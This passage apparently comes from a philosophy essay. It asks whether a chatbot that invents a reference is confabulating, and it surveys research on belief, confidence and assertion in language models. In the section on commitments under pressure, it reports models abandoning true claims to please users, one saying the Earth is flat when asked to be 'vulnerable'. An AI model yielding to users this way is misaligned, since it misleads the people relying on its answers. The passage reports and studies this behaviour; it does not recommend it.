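*Are language models rational?* (2024) sets out a simple argument that language models have beliefs: many models can correctly name the capital of France, so we naturally say that they know it, and knowledge is a kind of belief. Even if this argument works for the capital of France, it can't apply to the student's reference, because nobody can know that a non-existent article exists.

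The same paper raises the difficulty that a belief is correct only if it is true, while a model in the first stage of training succeeds when it predicts the next word of a text, whether or not the text is true. By that standard, there may be nothing wrong with the invented reference, because it is the kind of line that usually follows such a request.

Another approach is to judge belief by behaviour alone. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, whom *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) quotes, suggests that a model believes something if it consistently says so when asked directly. If the student asked ten times, the chatbot would believe in the article if it named the same one every time, but not if it named a different one each time. On this test, the arbitrary errors that Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations are not beliefs, but errors that the model repeats however the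 question is worded are. The test is easy to apply but undemanding, since a talking doll that repeats a recorded sentence could pass it.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, prefer to look inside the model. We can find out what people believe by offering them bets, they point out, but a model can't receive the winnings. On the other hand, researchers can inspect and alter everything inside a model, which they can't do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for an internal state to count as belief-like, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

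- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** it is roughly consistent, does not change when someone rewords a sentence, and extends to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way for different subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
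- **Use:** the model's output depends on it.

To look for such a state, researchers train a probe, a separate program that predicts from a model's internal activity whether the model is treating a sentence as true. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built probes that did this with impressive accuracy, but their sentences included no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently detected something that was merely correlated with truth in the original sentences.

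Later work is more persuasive. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) describes a study by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found patterns of activity in two Llama models that tracked whether a sentence was true. When they shifted this activity, the models treated false statements as true and true statements as false. This is evidence that the models also use these patterns when they process statements.

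The probes were built on settled facts, so none of this shows what happens when a model invents a reference. If the model's activity marked the cited article as real, the answer would look like an honest false belief. It would be hard to say that the model believed its answer if the activity marked the article as unreal or didn't mark it either way.

### Whether one belief predicts many answers

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, September 2026) presents a test that does not require looking inside a model. A person's belief lets us predict many of his actions, and the test checks whether a single degree of belief predicts a model's answers in the same way.

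Nine models were tested on 500 cases of each of three kinds. They had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two versions of a social science experiment produced the higher result. For each case, the models answered 16 separate questions, some about how likely something was and others about what to decide, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet.

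Smolin and Wilder assumed that a number z between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. For yes-or-no decisions, they used this formula:

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × (log-odds of z)

The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). Because β is positive, a higher degree of belief makes "yes" more likely, and α and β determine the degree of belief above which "yes" is more likely than "no". The researchers estimated z from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

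One of the bets, for example, gains four points if the patient has the disease and loses one if he doesn't, so it is worth taking whenever the probability of disease is above 20%. A model that gives a probability of 30% should accept, since it would gain 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5 points on average. If it refuses, its decision is inconsistent with the probability it gave.

They mostly did fit in the most capable models. The predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For the best models, the answer to one plain question about probability was over 90% as useful for prediction as all the other answers together. Weaker models were less predictable, and their threshold for certainty was often higher when the same decision was presented as a bet.

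This is better evidence about guiding action than anyone has for HW. But the models' "actions" were only more answers, and a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models have beliefs, as Smolin and Wilder acknowledge. It is also unclear whether the belief would be the model's. In two of the models, about half of the variation in stated probability for a given case depended on the reasoning the model had just written, so the belief may belong to one conversation more than to the model as a whole.

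The experiment also tested judgements about evidence in front of the model, whereas the student's chatbot was supposed to recall an article. Researchers could adapt the design by asking a chatbot how likely the article is to exist, whether to bet on its existence and whether to cite it in a medical guideline. If the chatbot gave the reference without a warning but then put the chance that the article exists at 10%, we would have good reason to say that it never believed the article existed.

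### Commitments under pressure

A person who can't answer a clever sceptic will usually still believe that two and two make four. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, May 2026) reports an attempt to find commitments this stable in language models, using five candidates: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round, that evolution is true, that the Moon landings happened and that Madrid is the capital of Spain.

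They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026. In each conversation, the user challenged the model up to 20 times without offering any specific evidence against the fact. Some challenges were emotional, such as the user saying that they and the model were partners and that partners need shared beliefs. Others were philosophical, such as the argument that a model has only statistical patterns and so can't really know anything.

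Every model changed its answer at some point, the older ones typically within three to eight turns. One older model generated the claim that the Earth was flat after the user asked it to be "vulnerable". Some newer models kept their answers when the user appealed to friendship but changed them in response to the philosophical arguments.

Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and counted a single lapse in any run against the model. Suspending judgement counted as a lapse, just as endorsing the falsehood did. They did not test people with the same conversations, and they allow that a model might have been playing along. They conclude only that these five commitments lacked the protection one would expect of core beliefs, which is compatible with the models having beliefs of a more ordinary kind.

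Language models withdraw true claims as well as false ones under pressure. If the student says that she can't find the article and the chatbot apologises, the apology is therefore poor evidence of what the chatbot believed earlier. Confabulating patients often make the opposite error and hold on to false claims, like the man in Berne who insisted that he was in Bordeaux.

### "It is raining, but I don't believe it"

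The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed something absurd about saying "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Both halves could be true at once, since it often rains without our knowing. The usual explanation is that by asserting that it is raining, the speaker presents himself as believing it, and then he denies that he does.

In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether 12 models recognise the absurdity. They wrote 200 sentences of this type, such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", and asked the models whether it made sense for a speaker to say them. Overall, the models accepted these sentences less often than ordinary ones but more often than contradictions. People rank the three kinds of sentence in the same order.

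The models' answers also depended on what Robin was doing. In one version, a teacher had asked her to read a sentence from a worksheet and add a comment, so she was not asserting the first half of what she said. This raised acceptance by 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering and by 40 when they did not. For ordinary sentences, acceptance changed by only 6 and 15 points, respectively.

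Zheng and colleagues then checked whether these judgements came from thinking about Robin's state of mind. They asked the models in which of 12 situations she would say the sentence and, separately, which situations she might be in if she had said it. The two sets of answers should have matched but often didn't. With reasoning switched on, the models in each family accepted, on average, between 27% and 58% of the situations in which they had answered that she would not say the sentence as ones she might be in. Some models mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox "as a fact about sentences".

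That seems right, though a philosophy student may also know the paradox mainly as a textbook example. The experiment is better evidence of how models understand assertion than of whether they assert anything, because Robin was always the speaker.

Asking the chatbot whether it believes its own reference might not help either. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, gave ten models statements such as "I believe that X" and then asked "Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is always yes, but the models often got it wrong when X was false, because they checked whether X was true. Telling them not to check raised their accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81% for "believe" and similar verbs. These questions were about the user's beliefs, but if models treat questions about their own beliefs the same way, the student would only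 get a second opinion on whether the article exists.

### Whether the chatbot should have known

Hirstein's "should know" means that a properly working system would have caught the error. Applying this to a chatbot requires some idea of what the chatbot is for. Williams and Bayne cite the philosophers Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, who think that a model trained only to predict text may have no function beyond producing probable sentences. If so, it is working properly when it invents a plausible reference. But developers train chatbots further, partly to give correct answers, and this may give the chatbots the function of being informative, in which case an invented reference is a malfunction.

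Some evidence also suggests that models often contain information that could have prevented the error. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to predict, before trying a question, whether they could answer it. The predictions were fairly good, though less reliable for unfamiliar kinds of question.

In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2023), Ayush Agrawal and colleagues took references that a model had produced and asked the model several times, in separate conversations, who the authors were. The names tended to agree for real articles and differ for invented ones. The student could therefore have found good reason for doubt without going to a library. But this shows only that the model's answers vary, which is not the same as the model having an internal signal that a reference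 is invented.

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Javier Ferrando and colleagues found activity inside Google's Gemma 2 models that indicated whether a name was familiar, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they strengthened the signal for familiarity, the chat model made up facts about unknown people it would otherwise have declined to discuss, and when they strengthened the signal for unfamiliarity, it declined to answer questions about well-known people.

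Sometimes a model contains information that its output doesn't reflect. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Hadas Orgad and colleagues trained classifiers on models' internal activity to predict whether an answer was correct. For some questions, a model usually answered wrongly, but a classifier could pick out the right answer from the model's many attempts. The classifiers did much worse on types of question they had not been trained on, so they were probably not detecting a general signal of truth.

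A classifier's success also doesn't show that the model itself could have used the information. Doctors measured DS's skin response to faces, but measuring it did not give DS access to the result. Ferrando and colleagues' evidence is stronger because changing the signal changed the answer.

This evidence supports condition 5 but makes it less clear that condition 4 is met. If a signal of unfamiliarity counts as knowing that the reference is baseless, then the chatbot knew, and by Hirstein's definition it was not confabulating. The best reply is that an unused signal isn't knowledge. A nurse with an unread test result in her pocket does not know what it says, although she should.

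It is easier to say that a chatbot should have known if it had a search engine and didn't use it. Reynolds says that a system has "corrective control" only if it can detect and repair a new error by a sufficiently independent route. Looking up the article is an independent check, whereas asking the same model to review its answer is not very independent, because the review comes from the same training.

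### What confidence amounts to

The reference's confident tone is mainly evidence of how people write references. Bibliographies don't include hedges such as "probably volume 12", so a model trained on them will rarely hedge a reference. By contrast, when HW states the length of his marriage without hesitation, his manner is some evidence of how sure he feels.

A model can also be asked to state its confidence as a number, but that number can be badly wrong. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5-turbo school mathematics problems along with misleading information. Its average stated confidence was 93%, but it got only 2.3% of the answers right. GPT-3.5-turbo is an old model, and Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that the probabilities models state now fit much better with their other answers. A model can still be overconfident when its answers are consistent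 with each other.

Confident people also tend to keep their view when challenged. *AssertBench* (Lee and Chowdhary, 2025) gave seven models, all since replaced, 2,000 true statements, with the user claiming either that a statement was true or that it was false. Most models had been more confident about the statements on which they later held firm. OpenAI's o3-mini had an average stated confidence of 89% where it held firm and 71% where it changed its verdict to agree with the user. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet the averages were 81% and 78%, and GPT-4o-mini had been less confident where it held firm. Most of the models also held firm more often on statements they had initially misjudged. So a model's stated confidence can indicate whether it will hold firm, as confidence does in people, but not reliably.

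A third measure of confidence is how much a model's answers agree when it is asked the same question repeatedly. Agreement may well be low for an invented reference, even when the model words its answer with certainty and gives a high number for its confidence. Condition 6 is disputed because nobody has settled which of these measures Hirstein's word "confident" should refer to when the speaker is a machine.

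### Who, if anyone, asserts that the article exists

The case that the chatbot is making an assertion is stronger than it may seem. If asserting something means taking responsibility for defending it, a chatbot behaves much like someone making an assertion. When the student asks about the article, the chatbot can explain why it is relevant, correct a detail or withdraw the reference. Williams and Bayne add that chatbots do different things with words. Nobody complains if a short story the student requested contains an invented reference, which suggests that we take the chatbot to be stating facts when it answers a question and telling a story when it writes fiction.

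Many philosophers nevertheless hold that chatbots assert nothing. Some say that chatbots don't understand their own words, or that they lack the intentions that assertion requires. If ants happened to trace a true sentence in the sand, they would not have asserted it. Others say that assertion requires keeping track of what the listener believes.

Butlin and Viebahn argue instead that an asserter must be open to sanctions. Listeners must be able to keep track of its credibility, it must be sensitive to their doing so, and losing credibility must be bad for it. They think that some chatbots meet the first two requirements, since human ratings shape their training, but not the third, because nothing is bad for a chatbot. They compare such a chatbot to a thermometer that recalibrates itself when enough people press a button to complain, but that still makes no assertions.

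Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reply that theories of this kind are "too anthropocentric", and that a more abstract theory of assertion could include machines. Williams and Bayne answer, fairly, that someone would first have to produce such a theory and show that it was better. Confabulation suggests a more specific doubt about sanctions, because a patient who forgets every conversation within minutes can hardly respond to his loss of credibility, yet few people would say that he asserts nothing.

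Williams and Bayne think that chatbots perform "proto-assertions". A toddler who says "zoo!" when asked about her day is doing something like asserting that she went to the zoo, though she may not fully understand the word or the rules for making claims. Williams and Bayne think that chatbots likewise have some features of asserters and have others only in part. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel object to this kind of view because they think assertion doesn't come in degrees, any more than promising or betting does. But children learn to assert, and it is hard to believe that they do so all at once. A better objection is that the term "proto-assertion" explains as little by itself as "half-belief" does, since it leaves open whether the student is entitled to complain to the chatbot.

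A user given a false reference by a language model might do better to complain to the company behind it. Philip Nickel compares machine speech to that of an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to buy flour, where the request she makes is really his. Williams and Bayne reply that the father knew what he wanted her to say, while nobody at the company chose or approved the false reference. The comparison works better for a police department that lets a system issue traffic fines and stands by all of them.

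Holding a company or a user legally responsible for a chatbot's false answer does not settle whether the chatbot asserted anything. A company can be responsible for something it did not assert, as a carmaker is for faulty brakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong advice about fares from the chatbot on its website. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers had asserted that those decisions existed, whether or not ChatGPT had.

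Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue instead in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024) that ChatGPT produces bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to truth. A liar, by contrast, has to pay attention to the truth in order to hide it. They distinguish "hard" bullshit, in which the speaker also tries to mislead people about what he is up to, from "soft" bullshit, which requires no such intention. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, because its designers built it to write convincing text. On this account, its true answers are bullshit as well. They also reject the term "confabulation", because it suggests that something unusual happens when the answer is false.

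Herrmann and Levinstein provide the best reply to the claim that all of a language model's output is indifferent to truth, though they direct it at a different opponent. They warn against inferring how a system works from what it was trained to do. Evolution favoured people who had more surviving children, yet people track the truth at least some of the time because it is useful. A model might likewise track the truth because this helps it predict text, and Marks and Tegmark's experiment suggests that some models do. If so, the claim is too sweeping.

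Frankfurt's account of bullshit fits HW poorly, because he was trying to say how long he had been married, but it fits the invented reference much better. The chatbot would probably have used the same wording whether or not the article existed, even if the model contained some sign that it did not. If the chatbot has no beliefs, it is therefore closer to Frankfurt's bullshitter than to Hirstein's patients, although a bullshitter, unlike the chatbot, could have cared about the truth.

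### Leaving belief out of the definition

Dropping condition 2 would avoid the dispute. The remaining conditions would need rewriting, because "does not know" and "should know" assume a speaker who can know things. Confabulation might be redefined as a claim that is worded without doubt, comes from a process unlikely to produce truths, and involves no intent to deceive. The student's reference meets this definition whatever we think about the minds of chatbots. Researchers who count such errors could keep using the word without first settling what a belief is.

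Dropping condition 2 would also let the definition cover patients who deny their paralysis but never use the arm. Hirstein wanted to describe these patients too, but if Marcus is right about belief, Hirstein's definition excludes them. Most of the clinical definitions don't require belief either, so the new definition would be closer to medical practice.

But this definition might be too broad. A stopped clock shows a definite time without good grounds, has no intent to deceive, and is almost always wrong. If showing the time counts as making a claim, the clock confabulates. We could exclude it by requiring that the speaker be able to answer questions about its claim, as chatbots and most patients can. Or we could keep a version of condition 5 and require that the system have some means of catching the error that failed to work. That would exclude the clock but not a chatbot that has an internal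 signal that a topic is unfamiliar and fails to use it. But then we would have to examine the inside of each model to tell whether it confabulates.

We would also learn less about a person from the word "confabulation" than we do under Hirstein's definition, because a doctor would have to find out separately whether the dentist believed his patients were waiting.
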